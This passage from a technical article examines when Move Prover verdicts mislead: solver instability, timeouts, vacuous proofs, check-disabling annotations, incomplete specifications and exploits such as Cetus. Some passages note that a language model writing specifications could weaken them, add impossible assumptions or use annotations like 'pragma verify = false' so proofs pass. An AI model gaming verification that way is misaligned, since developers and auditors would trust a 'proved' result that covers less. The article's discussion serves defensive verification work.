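f(x+1) > f(x) for every x
f(0) > 0
f(3) < 0
```

These statements contradict each other. Applying the first one to 0, 1 and 2 shows that f(3) is greater than f(0) and therefore positive. To avoid endless chains of such steps, solvers give each new term a depth and stop at a limit. Suppose the limit is 3 and each step adds 1 to the depth. The term f(1) then has depth 1 and f(2) has depth 2, so the solver can take the third step and find the contradiction.

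We can now add a second rule that leads directly from f(0) to f(2) but adds 3 to the depth. If the solver happens to use this rule first, it records f(2) at depth 3, and the next step would go over the limit. It then returns "unknown", although the contradiction is still there.

Cebeci and colleagues measured the effect on 55 formulas, mostly from programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. They made 99 variants of each by changing the random seed, shuffling the assumptions and renaming variables. With the older version of Z3, 27 of the 55 formulas came back "proved" for some variants and "unknown" for others. After the team corrected how Z3 counts depth, only 4 did. The correction has been part of Z3 since version 5.0, so upgrading the solver alone can change a verdict. Researchers had selected the benchmark's formulas for being unstable, so these rates are far higher than a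 typical project would see. The correction did little to reduce timeouts, which still affected about a third of all runs.

In *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026) tested a broader mix of formulas with Z3 and cvc5, the two solvers that the Move Prover can use. They changed only the order of the assertions, and called a formula unstable if its running time varied very widely or if only some of its versions finished within the time limit. In randomly chosen groups, 0% to 9% of formulas were unstable, compared with 1% to 29% in groups of difficult formulas. Harder formulas also tended to vary more.

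The Move Prover has had the same problem, although none of these formulas came from it. Dill and colleagues recall that in 2020, some properties timed out unpredictably after small changes to Diem's framework. The current prover uses a fixed random seed by default, which makes repeated runs on identical input more consistent but doesn't help when someone renames a variable.

If the solver is sound, a proof is valid even when other attempts failed, so trying several random seeds can reduce false rejections without adding false acceptances. Certora also notes that slight changes to the input that don't alter the property often make a difficult problem manageable.

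### Is a timeout a sign of a fault?

The Diem team had a more pessimistic rule of thumb. Dill and colleagues write that if the prover's September 2020 version timed out on an example, the example was probably wrong.

Wrong code might time out because reporting an error can take the solver longer than proving a claim. To prove a claim, the solver only needs to find a contradiction, which may take a few steps. To report an error, it needs values that satisfy every assumption, including assumptions about every address or every integer. It can keep applying those assumptions without ever finishing. The team often got a timeout even when they used the prover to check that `false` holds at the end of a function, a claim that should fail whenever the function can return. A timeout also made the error very hard to find because it came with no counterexample.

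However, the team had already disabled the properties that always timed out and those that timed out unpredictably. This removed many cases where correct code would have timed out. About half a dozen timeouts remained in the framework, and all disappeared when the team improved the prover. The paper gives no count of the timeouts that turned out to be errors.

The rule works only if correct code rarely times out. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 contracts are faulty and that half of the faulty ones time out. If 2% of the 800 correct contracts also time out, 100 of the 116 timeouts (86%) come from faulty code. If 25% of the correct contracts time out, the share falls to 100 of 300 (33%). These figures are invented, and no Move study has measured the real ones for machine-written code.

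Evidence from other verifiers suggests that "not proved" may not mean the code is wrong. *Quokka* (2025) tested loop invariants written by language models and examined 50 timeouts by hand. In some of them, the invariant was correct and trivial. For example, one loop started two variables at zero and added 1 to both on every pass, but the solver timed out before proving that they were equal.

*TLAPS-Bench* (2026) covers a different task, in which AI agents write proofs about system designs in the language TLA+. Of 2,068 failed attempts, only 21 were timeouts. In 1,455, the agent left the proof incomplete, often because it hadn't found a strong enough invariant. In another 537, it passed the whole claim to automatic provers without breaking it into smaller steps. Most of these failures therefore show only that the agent didn't find a proof, not that the claim was false.

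People who verify Move code also struggle to prove correct properties. CertiK's *The Move Prover Quality Assurance of Formal Verification* describes the main challenge of verification as convincing the tool of something "obviously true". A model that can run the prover will probably fix errors that come with a clear counterexample before it submits the code. Timeouts would then make up a larger share of the remaining failures, on correct and faulty code alike. The Diem rule is a reason to look closely at a timeout, but a timeout is weak evidence that a machine-written contract is faulty.

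### What separate labels would tell a reader

Fu and colleagues' tool distinguishes four outcomes: success, a counterexample, a timeout and a compilation error. A reader would learn more from knowing which of the three failures occurred than from "not proved", although each can have several causes.

| The prover reports | Possible causes | How to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| A counterexample | Faulty code, faulty specification, missing invariant, weak callee specification, unreachable state | Run the code on the values. If the violation is real, compare the code and the specification with the intention |
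| A timeout or "unknown" | A hard proof about correct code, or an error that the solver can't pin down | Try more time, another seed, a simpler specification or a lemma |
| A compilation or translation error | Invalid specification, unsupported feature, fault in the prover | Read the error message |

Confusing these outcomes can do damage when software acts on them automatically. *Enhancing LLM-based Specification Generation via Program Slicing and Logical Deletion* (2025) describes such a case with AutoSpec, a tool that has a language model propose specifications for C programs and uses a verifier to remove the bad ones. The model proposed three candidates for an expression that should decrease on every pass of a loop. The verifier reported the first as a syntax error and did not check whether any of them was true. AutoSpec deleted that candidate as if it had been found false. After two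 rounds, it had kept an incorrect candidate, and the mistake carried over to the next loop.

Grieskamp and colleagues use more specific labels. Their analysis tool reports loops that lack an invariant. It marks an abort condition "partial" if it is incomplete because a called function has no abort specification, and "sathard" if it is exact but likely to be hard for the solver, like the first one for `pow`. The model can use these reports to decide whether to write an invariant, specify another function or simplify a condition. Its instructions also forbid weakening a specification just to avoid a timeout, because the proof would then succeed only by covering less.

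They also keep timeouts separate when they test specifications with mutants, copies of the code that each contain one deliberate fault. A good specification should make the prover reject every mutant. If the prover times out on one, they record the result as "unmeasured", because a timeout doesn't show that the specification caught the fault.

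## When does "proved" rest on something false or unchecked?

Engineers at the security company CertiK verified a contract with the Move Prover, then deliberately broke the code in a way the specification clearly ruled out, and the prover still accepted it. The usual explanation for an accepted mutant, that the specification is too weak to detect the fault, does not fit this case.

### How CertiK proved `false`

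The contract creates a new coin and lets its owner mint more of it. In outline, the function works like this:

```
init(account):
  abort unless the address of account is 0x1234
  burn_cap, freeze_cap, mint_cap = coin::initialize(account, ...)
  store mint_cap in a CapStore at that address
  destroy burn_cap and freeze_cap
```

The Aptos Framework's `coin::initialize` returns three capabilities, which are permissions to burn coins, freeze accounts and mint coins. The specification of `init` had a single `ensures` clause, which required a `CapStore` to exist at the owner's address after the function ran. The prover reported success in about a second.

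CertiK then replaced the line that stores the minting permission with one that destroys it. The function no longer created a `CapStore`, but the prover still reported success. It even accepted `ensures false`, which no function that returns can satisfy.

The cause was a placeholder specification in the framework. `coin::initialize` checks that the account owns the module that defines the coin, and it gets that module's address from `coin_address`. The prover couldn't yet handle the type information that `coin_address` uses, so someone had specified that the function always returns 0x0. The function was opaque, so the prover used this specification and ignored the function's body.

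Let a be the account's address and r the result of `coin_address`. For `init` to return, three statements had to be true:

```
(1)  a = 0x1234    the check in init passed
(2)  r = 0x0       the specification of coin_address
(3)  r = a         the check in coin::initialize passed
```

No values satisfy all three, so `init` always aborts in the prover's model. The solver therefore can't find a counterexample to any `ensures` clause, and every such clause passes. This is a vacuous proof, one that succeeds because its assumptions contradict each other or because the specification requires nothing.

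On the real blockchain, `coin_address` returns 0x1234 and `init` can succeed. CertiK calls the prover's behaviour sound, which is fair because its conclusion followed from its assumptions. But anyone relying on the "proved" verdict would have had code that breaks its specification when it runs.

The specification had no `aborts_if` lines, so the prover accepted any abort behaviour. Listing the real reasons to abort would probably have exposed the problem, because the prover's model of `init` also aborted when none of them applied, and the prover would have reported that as an error.

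CertiK repaired the proof by deleting the false clause, which left `coin_address` free to return any address. The solver then had to check the case where r equals a and `init` returns, and CertiK could verify the contract properly. Leaving a result unrestricted can cause false rejections, as with `withdraw` earlier, but it can't introduce a contradiction. Aptos has since removed the limitation and corrected the specification.

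One line in another codebase made the proof worthless. The contract's developers had made no mistake themselves, and rereading the contract would not have revealed the problem.

### The two inconsistency flags

CertiK used two of the prover's options to trace the problem. The first, `--check-inconsistency`, adds an impossible assertion to everything the prover checks. Aptos Labs explains that if verification still passes, the specification is vacuous. The second, `--unconditional-abort-as-inconsistency`, also treats a function that always aborts as an inconsistency.

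When CertiK used only the first flag, the prover gave no warning, because a function that always aborts isn't contradictory in itself. When CertiK used both flags, the prover reported an inconsistent assumption that might allow any postcondition to pass.

CertiK now uses the flags routinely but warns that they miss some inconsistencies. It gives no example, but one could be a contradiction that affects only one branch of a function. Suppose `init` took an extra argument, created the coin only if that argument was true, and otherwise returned immediately. The impossible assertion would fail on the branch that returns immediately, so the prover would report no inconsistency. But it would accept any claim about the result of the branch that creates the coin.

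An assumption can also be false without contradicting anything. Suppose an opaque fee function's specification gives a fee of zero, but its code charges 3%. If nobody has checked that specification against the code, the prover could accept a caller's specification that users receive the full amount. Neither flag would catch the error, because a fee of zero is logically possible.

The Diem team found that an attempt to prove `false` can also time out, which doesn't show whether the assumptions are consistent.

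The prover runs the consistency check only on request. Rust Digger's older copy of the developers' notes, *Tests for the Move Prover*, warns that the prover's own tests all "trivially pass" if nobody has configured the tools they need. An automated gate should therefore confirm that verification ran and that it reported no errors.

Language models can introduce contradictions of their own. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes an example in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A model had to formalize a deliberately wrong step: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the right answer is 45). The model declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the assumption is impossible and the false conclusion becomes provable. According to the paper, the researchers who reported this case found similar errors in every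 fine-tuned model they tested for the task, and the errors were worst in the models that were best at formalizing correct statements.

The equivalent in Move would be a clause such as `requires amount > MAX_U64` for a 64-bit amount. The prover would assume this condition, which can never be true, and so accept every other clause. The consistency check should catch this contradiction because it affects the whole function.

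### Annotations that switch off or narrow a check

The false clause about `coin_address` was labeled `[abstract]`. The prover uses an abstract condition when it checks a function's callers, but it doesn't check the condition against the function's own code. According to a comment in Diem's source code, a proof that the two match would generally be necessary but "is currently not done". Aptos makes the person who writes the specification responsible for ensuring that they match.

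Abstract conditions have legitimate uses. The documentation gives the example of a hash function, which turns data into a number through a complicated calculation. Callers rarely depend on the exact number, so the specification can replace the calculation with an unknown function. This makes the proof easier without relying on a false value like 0x0.

Aptos documents several other annotations that reduce what the prover checks:

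| Annotation | Effect |
|---|---|
| `pragma verify = false` | Skips a function, or every function in a module that doesn't switch checking back on |
| `pragma verify_duration_estimate` | Skips a function if its estimated checking time is above the time limit |
| `[deactivated]` | Leaves out a single condition |
| `pragma intrinsic` | Ignores a function's code and uses a version built into the prover |
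| `[abstract]` | Gives callers a condition that the prover doesn't compare with the code |
| `assume` | Ignores every execution in which the stated condition is false |
| `axiom` | Adds a general fact about specification functions without proof |
| `pragma aborts_if_is_partial` | Allows aborts that the specification doesn't list |

The `assume` statement is easy to misuse because it looks like a check. In one of the documentation's examples, a function adds x and y, and under its specification, the sum must be greater than 2y. This fails if x is 3 and y is 5. With `assume x > y` before the addition, the prover accepts the function, but the statement has no effect on the blockchain, so a caller can still supply 3 and 5.

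Diem's version of the prover had two more annotations of this kind. `addition_overflow_unchecked` turned off overflow checks for additions of 64-bit and 128-bit numbers, and `assume_no_abort_from_here` made the prover ignore a function's aborts.

Skipping one function can also undermine the proofs of others. Suppose a developer marks `withdraw` as opaque, specifies that it reduces the balance by exactly `coins`, and sets `verify = false`. If the code takes twice that amount, the prover misses the error because `verify = false` turns off the check of `withdraw` itself. When the prover checks `transfer`, which calls `withdraw`, it uses the specification of `withdraw` instead of its code, so it misses the error there too.

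The annotations that suspend invariants are less dangerous because they move a check instead of removing it. `disable_invariants_in_body` postpones the check until the end of the function, and `delegate_invariants_to_caller` passes it to the calling code.

All these annotations appear in the specification, so a model that writes the specification can use them. A developer may have a good reason to skip a slow proof, but a run without errors doesn't show which functions the prover skipped. A gate would have to search for these annotations separately, both in the contract and in the modules it imports.

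### Approximations in the Aptos Framework

Even experts who want a thorough proof sometimes have to leave parts unchecked. Park and colleagues describe four such compromises in their verification of the Aptos Framework, each leaving a different gap.

The function `block_prologue` must never abort because it runs at the start of every block. The proof that it never aborts depends on a list of `requires` clauses. For example, the block's proposer must be either a reserved address or an active validator. If it is a validator, the new block's timestamp must be later than the time already recorded on the blockchain.

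The prover can't check these conditions at the call because the caller is the virtual machine, which is outside the prover's scope, so the team audited the call by hand. If the audit missed a case in which the virtual machine passes an old timestamp, the function could abort and stop the network without contradicting the proof. A later change to the virtual machine could cause the same problem, and rerunning the Move Prover wouldn't reveal it.

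The team also unrolled some complex or nested loops, so the prover checked only a limited number of passes instead of using a loop invariant. Suppose a loop adds 1,000 coins per validator to a total that can hold at most 65,535. The total overflows on the 66th pass, so checking only the first ten would miss the error.

The team checked 128-bit arithmetic on 8-bit numbers for functions such as powers and square roots. This makes the problem far easier because an 8-bit number has only 256 possible values, but it can miss faults that appear only with large numbers. Suppose a function multiplies two inputs and stores the product in 128 bits. The product of two 128-bit inputs can overflow, but a check on 8-bit inputs would miss this because their product is at most 65,025. This risk is practical, since the Cetus attack exploited a faulty overflow check on large numbers.

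Finally, the team left some non-linear functions uninterpreted when it verified the code that calls them. Non-linear functions include those that multiply or divide two variables. For an uninterpreted function, the solver assumes only that equal inputs produce equal results, so a caller proved correct on that basis is correct whatever the function returns. But the proof of the caller doesn't establish that the function calculates the right number, and if the specification also declares that the function never aborts, someone has to check that separately.

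The framework's proofs still have value. The team documented the assumptions about `block_prologue` in its specification, which gave the auditors a precise list to work from. But a gate that recorded only "proved" would not distinguish a function checked on 8-bit numbers from one checked on every possible input.

### The software that a proof depends on

Even if every assumption is true and every check is on, the verdict depends on several programs that could contain faults of their own.

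| Component | What a fault could do |
|---|---|
| Compiler | Translate a specification clause into a weaker one |
| The prover's translation | Leave out something the bytecode can do |
| Boogie | Build the wrong formula |
| SMT solver | Answer "unsatisfiable" when a violation exists |
| Bytecode verifier and virtual machine | Run the contract differently from the prover's model |

The prover works on the bytecode, so its result depends less on the compiler than in many verification systems. But the compiler also processes the specification, and a gate has to make sure that it deploys the same bytecode the prover checked.

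The prover's translation has several complicated steps. One is the choice of copies for generic functions, which Dill and colleagues supported only with an informal argument. If that argument missed a case, the prover could accept a function that fails for one particular currency.

Boogie and the solvers have a longer record. CertiK points out that industry had used Boogie for over a decade. Running both Z3 and cvc5 on a contract would give some protection against a fault in either solver. It wouldn't protect against a fault in the translation, because both solvers would receive formulas with the same mistake.

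In Lean, a language model or other software can search for a proof, but a small program called the kernel then checks every step of the result. A 2026 presentation from Lean lists several independently written kernels and argues that disagreements between them can expose bugs. It also calls the amount of software that Dafny users have to trust "vast". The same criticism applies to the Move Prover, which, like Dafny, depends on a large translation, Boogie and a solver.

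A small kernel doesn't protect against faults in the software that runs the verified program. kirancodes.me describes an experiment on lean-zip, a compression library with a Lean proof that decompressing compressed data gives back the original. A Claude agent ran the library more than 105 million times on generated inputs. It found no memory faults in the verified code, but it found one in Lean's runtime, the software that supports every running Lean program, and another fault in an unverified part of the library.

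### Runtime checks on Aptos

Before running a Move contract, the virtual machine checks its bytecode with a bytecode verifier. The verifier enforces the rules of the Move language, such as the rule that code outside a module can't create values of that module's private types. It doesn't check the contract's specification. The Move Prover assumes these language rules hold. If an attacker can break them, a proof that outside modules can't violate an invariant is no longer valid.

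*Defense-in-Depth Runtime Safety in Move* (Gao, Grieskamp and colleagues, 2026) describes real faults in this layer. In one, the bytecode verifier didn't check the type of an item that a program added to a list. An attacker could have defined a type with the same layout as a privileged `Capability`, added a fake capability to a list of genuine ones, and used it to perform an administrator's action. The Move compiler would not have produced such bytecode, but attackers can write it by hand. A participant in Aptos's bug bounty program found the fault before it reached production.

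A second fault, which auditors found before release, would have let an attacker duplicate a valuable asset by placing it inside a function value and copying the function. Move types have abilities that determine whether programs can copy, discard or store their values, and a valuable asset should not be copyable.

The third fault appeared after Move gained enums, types whose values take one of several forms with different fields. Carefully constructed bytecode could hold two mutable references to the same enum. A program could then change the enum's form through one reference while the other still pointed to a field of the old form. This fault was also reported through the bug bounty program, and nobody exploited it on the blockchain.

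To guard against faults like these, Aptos repeats the checks while a contract runs. The virtual machine tracks the type of each value and compares it with the type the next operation expects. It also checks a value's abilities before copying or storing it. If a check fails, the transaction aborts. In a mode that checks transactions after they commit, the block aborts instead, before its changes reach storage. The code for these checks is separate from the bytecode verifier, so the same programming mistake is unlikely to affect both.

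The runtime checker records which part of a value each reference points to. A write through one reference invalidates any others that the write could leave pointing to the wrong data. The program can still discard an invalid reference, but the transaction aborts if the program tries to use one.

In tests that simulated a busy exchange, type and ability checks reduced the number of transactions per second by 28–29%. Exempting the Aptos Framework from these checks cut the loss to 13–16%. Also moving the checks to idle processors cut it to 10–11% at the higher levels of parallelism. The exempt framework code still has to pass the compiler and the bytecode verifier.

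Reference checks added another 26–29% overhead when the team measured them alone, and they weren't yet live in production at the time of the paper. The Move Prover replaces references with copies because it assumes that the bytecode verifier has ruled out dangerous sharing. Until the reference checks go live, that assumption has less protection than the rules about types and abilities.

### The Lean proof of a borrow checker

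Another way to guard against such faults is to prove the checker itself correct. *Tracking Borrows with Regular Expressions* (Nowacki, Blackshear and colleagues, 2026) does this for a new version of Move's borrow checker, the part of the bytecode verifier that enforces the rules about references.

The new checker tracks which fields the program could follow to get from one reference to another. Suppose the program holds a reference to the field `f` of a record `s`. If the program then tries to replace all of `s`, the checker finds the path `f` from the record to the reference. It rejects the program because the replacement could leave the reference pointing to data that no longer exists. Writing to a different field of `s` would be safe, because no path leads from that field to the reference.

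The theorem proves that if the checker accepts a function and the functions it calls, that function never follows a reference to missing data, never makes a write that would invalidate a reference still in use, and never uses a value after moving it. The proof and its supporting code take up about 39,000 lines of Lean. One researcher produced them in roughly a month, making the main design decisions and having Anthropic's Claude write most of the proof.

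The researchers guarded against the kind of error that CertiK found. The theorem has 23 preconditions about the program and its starting state. If they contradicted each other, the theorem would be true but useless, because no program could satisfy them all. The researchers wrote a test that checks all the preconditions for a given program, and 31 example programs passed. This shows that the preconditions can all be true at once, but not that every real contract meets them.

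The proof leaves out generic types, abilities and operations on global storage. The last omission matters for the account example on Aptos because `withdraw` gets its reference directly from global storage. The proof also takes as given some information about references that the production checker has to compute.

If a prover relies on the borrow checker, a change to the language's borrowing rules can require a change to the prover's translation. Nowacki and colleagues' new checker allows a mutable and a read-only reference to the same variable to exist together. Dill and colleagues describe a stricter rule, and their translation replaces each read-only reference with a copy. Under the looser rule, a program could create a read-only reference, change the variable through the mutable one and then read the new value. A prover that had copied the variable when the read-only reference was created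 would still use the old value. The new checker is for Sui, which has its own provers, so this isn't evidence of a fault in the Aptos tool.

### Proofs about bytecode and proofs about a description

The theorem about the borrow checker applies to a version written in Lean, while the blockchain would run a separate implementation. Nowacki and colleagues compared the Lean version with the production checker on 156 test programs and confirmed that both accepted and rejected the same ones. They also ran the new implementation, which was not yet in production when they wrote, on all 292,141 packages published on Sui, and it accepted every one. These tests make a serious mismatch less likely, but the theorem doesn't rule one out.

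The same gap appears when a language model reads a program, writes a description of it in a language such as Lean, and proves something about the description. Tolmach and Klaus point out that the language model may leave an error out of the description or assume that two operations can't overlap. The proof can then be valid but not apply to the program.

They cite two examples from a benchmark of such descriptions. When researchers asked Claude to describe how the database etcd keeps its copies in agreement, its answer was very close to the published description of Raft, the general method etcd uses. That answer passed every check but had little to do with etcd's own code. A model's description of another system, ZooKeeper, kept old votes that the real program overwrites. Descriptions by leading models scored close to 100% for valid syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the code.

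The Move Prover avoids this problem by translating the bytecode mechanically. A model can write a bad specification, but it can't change what the prover takes the contract's code to do unless it uses an annotation that replaces the code, such as `intrinsic` or `[abstract]`. A mechanical translator can also be wrong, but its developers can fix a faulty rule once for every contract, whereas someone has to check each description a model writes. Tolmach and Klaus suggest running the description and the program on the same generated inputs and comparing the results, which can find differences but can't prove that none exist.

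It is also possible to prove that a contract's bytecode matches a more readable description of it. In *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens* (Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou, 2026), AI agents wrote such proofs in Lean for Ethereum contracts. For each possible call, the bytecode must either produce a result that the description allows or run out of gas (the fee that pays for computation). If the description is wrong about the bytecode's results, the proof fails.

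The agents completed proofs for 35 real contracts, including parts of the exchange Uniswap and the lending service Compound. The proofs for the nine contracts that the researchers studied in detail took 6 to 35 hours each, and four of these needed no human help after the first prompt.

These proofs depend on a formal model of Ethereum's virtual machine, on Lean's kernel and, for some large calculations, on Lean's compiler, but not on the contract's compiler, Boogie or an SMT solver. They don't cover the event records that contracts publish for outside software, so a contract could pass even if it published a record of a payment that it never made.

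## What can go wrong in code that meets an incomplete specification?

A contract that keeps false payment records can pass the Ethereum proofs because its specification is incomplete, meaning that at least one unwanted program satisfies it. The proof is still correct and relies on no false assumptions.

Let Sat(S) be the set of all programs that satisfy a specification S, and let Good be the set of programs that meet the intention. For a program P:

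```
P ∈ Sat(S)        what a sound proof establishes
P ∈ Good          what people want to know
Sat(S) ⊆ Good     what would connect the two
```

If the third line is true, every program that passes is acceptable. Otherwise, P may satisfy S but not the intention, and the proof can't rule this out. Adding a clause to S can shrink Sat(S) but never enlarge it, and every program satisfies an empty specification.

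### A transfer that also pays a third account

The specification of `transfer` fixes the new balances of the sender and the recipient, but it has no `modifies` clause. This version of the function body satisfies it:

```
let sender = Signer::address_of(from);
assert(sender != to);
withdraw(sender, amount);
deposit(to, amount);
// added
if (sender != @0xBAD && to != @0xBAD && exists<Account>(@0xBAD)) {
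  let b = &mut borrow_global_mut<Account>(@0xBAD).balance;
  if (*b <= Limits::max_u64() - amount) { *b = *b + amount };
}
```

Both `ensures` clauses hold because the new lines don't change the sender's or the recipient's balance. The `aborts_if` list is still exact because the new lines can't abort: they first check that the account at `0xBAD` exists and has room for the coins. The two invariants also hold, since they forbid balances that are too low or fall too fast, and the new lines only raise the balance at `0xBAD`. The prover would return "proved", and every transfer that passes those checks would create `amount` new coins for the owner of `0xBAD`.

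Move's rules against copying assets don't help here, because the balance is a plain number that the module declaring `Account` can set to anything the specification allows. The new lines could even take coins from an account that isn't part of the transaction, as long as each write took no more than `max_decrease` and left at least the minimum balance.

As Aptos documents, omitting `modifies` leaves every address open to change. The remedy is to restore the two clauses for `sender` and `to`.

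According to Dill and colleagues, the prover collects the permitted addresses in a set, here {sender, to}, and asserts before each write that the address belongs to the set. The added lines write to `0xBAD` only when it is neither the sender nor the recipient, so the assertion fails and the prover rejects the function. The version without those lines still passes.

Some specification languages have the opposite default. In Larch/C++, a language for specifying C++ programs, a function without a modifies clause may not change any existing object, according to *The Modifies Clause*. Forgetting the clause there would cause a false rejection instead of a false acceptance.

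A module-wide rule could also protect accounts not involved in a transfer, but it is easy to get wrong. Xu's *Research Report* gives a similar transfer function with an update invariant meant to ensure that these accounts stay unchanged. As printed, the invariant requires that *some* address exists for which, if its balance fell, another account gained the same amount and no others changed. Any address whose balance did not fall satisfies this, so the invariant excludes almost nothing. It needs to apply to *every* address. The developer would then also have to suspend it until the end of the function, because it is false between the withdrawal and the deposit.

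### Closing the gaps in a sorting specification

Suppose a function should sort a list of numbers, and its specification requires only that the output be in ascending order. A function that always returns an empty list passes. Here is what happens to the input [3, 1, 1] as the author adds clauses:

| Clause added | Unwanted output that still passes |
|---|---|
| The output is in ascending order | [ ] |
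| It has the same length as the input | [0, 0, 0] |
| Every output value occurs in the input | [1, 1, 1] |
| Every input value occurs in the output | [1, 3, 3] |
| Each value occurs equally often in both | None |

The last clause requires the output to be a rearrangement of the input, which makes the clauses about length and values unnecessary. Only [1, 1, 3] now passes. An auction contract whose sorting function met only one of the weaker specifications could lose bids or add false ones. Even all the clauses together don't limit how long the function takes, so a slow version could run out of gas on a long input.

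### Why requirements go missing

Sometimes a specification is incomplete because nobody thought of a requirement. In Xu's example, anyone can call `transfer`, and the function takes the sender as a plain address instead of a signer, so one user could send another user's money. The caption describes the program as fully specified, but no clause restricts who may spend from an account. The code is only an illustration, but it shows how an expert can specify balances, limits and abort conditions and still leave out permission.

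Other requirements are missing because they take too much effort to write or prove. The Diem team, for example, switched off properties that timed out. Such gaps can be hard to see in a long specification. Xu counted 8,372 lines of specification in Diem's payment system, of which about 800 covered the most critical safety properties, such as access control. About 500 more helped the prover check those 800. Most of the rest repeated what the code did in another notation, which adds little assurance.

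Finally, the specification language may have no way to state a requirement, or the requirement may concern something outside the code.

### What the Move Prover and Certora can express

Bartoletti, Crafa and Lipparini, in *Formal Verification in Solidity and Move*, compared the Move Prover with Certora's prover for Solidity as of early 2025. They wrote a bank, a vault and a betting contract in both languages. They described 66 desirable properties in English before trying to formalize them, which let them record properties that neither tool could express.

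| Property | Certora | Move Prover |
|---|---|---|
| A deposit increases the user's credit by the right amount | Yes | Yes |
| The vault's owner key and recovery key always differ | Yes | Yes |
| Only a user's own deposit can reduce the money in their wallet | One rule | A clause for every function |
| A second `finalize` or `cancel` right after the first must abort | Yes | No |
| Two deposits have the same effect as one deposit of their sum | Yes | No |
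| A key never changes, even briefly within a function | Yes | Generally no |
| Every successful transaction changes at least one user's credit | No | Yes |
| The bet's balance eventually reaches zero | No | No |
| Users with credit can always reduce it | No | No |

To protect an owner whose key has been stolen, the vault makes each withdrawal wait for a set time, during which someone with the recovery key can cancel it. The rule about a second `finalize` or `cancel` covers two transactions, whereas a Move specification describes one function call. A developer could write an extra function that makes both calls and specify that it always aborts, but both calls would see the same clock time, unlike two real transactions.

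Bartoletti and colleagues also describe an attack that the Move Prover would miss. In it, `finalize` replaces the stored receiver key with an attacker's, sends out the tokens and then restores the original key. The prover checks invariants in global storage, and if the code changes and restores the key while it holds a single reference, only the original key reaches global storage.

The last two rows matter because a contract that never pays out can satisfy many safety rules. The Move Prover can partly rule this out by proving that a particular function, such as the refund after a bet's deadline, doesn't abort under stated conditions. To specify this, the author has to know which function should release the money and what could block it.

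Move prevents some bugs even without a specification. The Solidity bank records credits as numbers, and a bug could make them add up to more than the bank holds. In the Move bank, the credits are the coins themselves, so they can't exceed what the bank holds. Bartoletti and colleagues conclude that Move code is easier to verify but Certora can express more properties. They expect that developers could add most of Certora's extra features to the Move Prover.

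### Requirements about the world outside the code

Bartoletti and Lipparini list transaction order and economic incentives among the ways to attack smart contracts. The market maker with the pricing formula y · a / (x + a) shows how such an attack can succeed against proved code. Suppose the pool holds 1,000 each of tokens A and B, uses the formula in both directions and charges no fee. A trader who pays in 100 A should receive 90 B. An attacker sees the pending trade and places one trade before it and another after it:

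| Trade | Paid in | Received | Reserves afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | 100 A | 90 B | 1,100 A and 910 B |
| Trader | 100 A | 75 B | 1,200 A and 835 B |
| Attacker | 90 B | 116 A | 1,084 A and 925 B |

The attacker gains 16 A, and the trader receives 15 B less. Every trade satisfies all four conditions on the pricing function. The usual defence is to let traders set a minimum payout and abort the trade if the pool can't meet it. A developer can specify that rule, but only after recognizing that the order of transactions matters.

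Proofs about a contract also depend on the people and machines that control its inputs. In 2026, the Ethereum service KelpDAO lost $292 million through its bridge, a system that carries messages between blockchains and releases assets in response. The bridge relied on a single outside verifier to confirm messages. According to Runtime Verification, which sells formal verification, a compromised verifier could forge a message and release the entire reserve, then $1.07 billion. The release function could therefore pay a thief while meeting a specification that allows payment only on confirmed messages.

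The security company OpenZeppelin concluded that a code review could not have resolved the problem. Runtime Verification argues that a formal model of the whole bridge would have exposed it, because the model would have had to include the verifier and what happens if it fails. The model might have led the team to require two verifiers. Even with two, a proof would still assume that no attacker controls both.

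A proof also can't rule out the use of a stolen key, because a signer shows only that someone used the right key. If an upgrade replaces the bytecode, the existing proof doesn't cover the new version.

### Would a specification have stopped the Cetus attack?

Cetus lets users deposit tokens for others to trade against. A deposit earns an amount of liquidity, L, which the user can later exchange for tokens. If p and q are the square roots of the lowest and highest prices at which the deposit is available, the charge in one of the tokens is:

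```
L · (q − p) · 2^64 / (p · q), rounded up
```

The code multiplies by 2^64 by shifting the binary digits 64 places to the left. The result fits in 256 bits only if the original number is less than 2^192. Ordinary multiplication in Move aborts when the result is too large, but a left shift silently drops the highest digits. The library function `checked_shlw` was supposed to catch this. Dedaub's *The Cetus AMM $200M Hack* (2025) reproduces the code, which in outline is:

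```
checked_shlw(n):
  if n > 2^256 − 2^192: return (0, true)       // overflow
  else: return (n shifted left by 64, false)
```

The limit should have been 2^192, but it was set too high, so the function missed almost every overflow. The attacker chose L so that L · (q − p) was slightly more than 2^192. The shift dropped the highest digit, and the charge came to one unit of the token. The formula gives about 3 × 10^25 units for the attacker's numbers. That is too large for the 64-bit result, so correct code would have aborted. According to Cetus, the attacker then removed the liquidity in several rounds to drain the pools.

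Dedaub reports that in early 2023, OtterSec found a similar unchecked shift in the Aptos version of the code and recommended a checked one. The faulty check appeared when the team moved the code to Sui. OtterSec and MoveBit audited that version and missed the fault, and Zellic found only minor issues in an April 2025 review. Dedaub suggests that the library may have been outside the auditors' scope. According to The Block, Cetus denied that the cause was a different arithmetic error described in an earlier audit report.

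None of these accounts mentions a formal specification. A short one would have been enough to expose the fault. If `value` and `overflow` are the function's two results, it could be:

```
aborts_if false;
ensures overflow == (n >= 2^192);
ensures !overflow ==> value == n * 2^64;
```

For n = 2^192, the code returns 0 and reports no overflow, which breaks both `ensures` clauses. According to ChainCatcher, the repaired code uses the same limit. OpenZeppelin notes that the bug was in a shared library, not in new mathematics, so one specification could have protected every contract that used the function.

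The author would have had to work out the limit independently. If a person or a model had copied it from the code and left out the last clause, the faulty function would have passed.

Specifications for overflow can have gaps. Liquidswap, an exchange on Aptos, had a function that adds two 128-bit numbers, a and b, and wraps around to zero if the sum is too large. Zellic's *Formal Verification* reproduces the function's specification. Two clauses define the result when a + b > M, where M is the largest 128-bit number, but one also requires a < M − b and the other b < M − a. Either condition means that a + b < M, so these clauses never apply. The remaining clauses would accept a function that returned 0 after every overflow. The specification also had no `aborts_if` line, so a function that always aborted would pass too. Zellic proposed a replacement that requires the function never to abort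 and to return (a + b) mod (M + 1).

A broader clause could have stopped the Cetus attack without anyone having to think about shifts. The security company Cyfrin explains that the attack worked because the charge no longer matched the liquidity that the pool credited. The function that calculates the charge could have had this clause:

```
charge · p · q  ≥  L · (q − p) · 2^64
```

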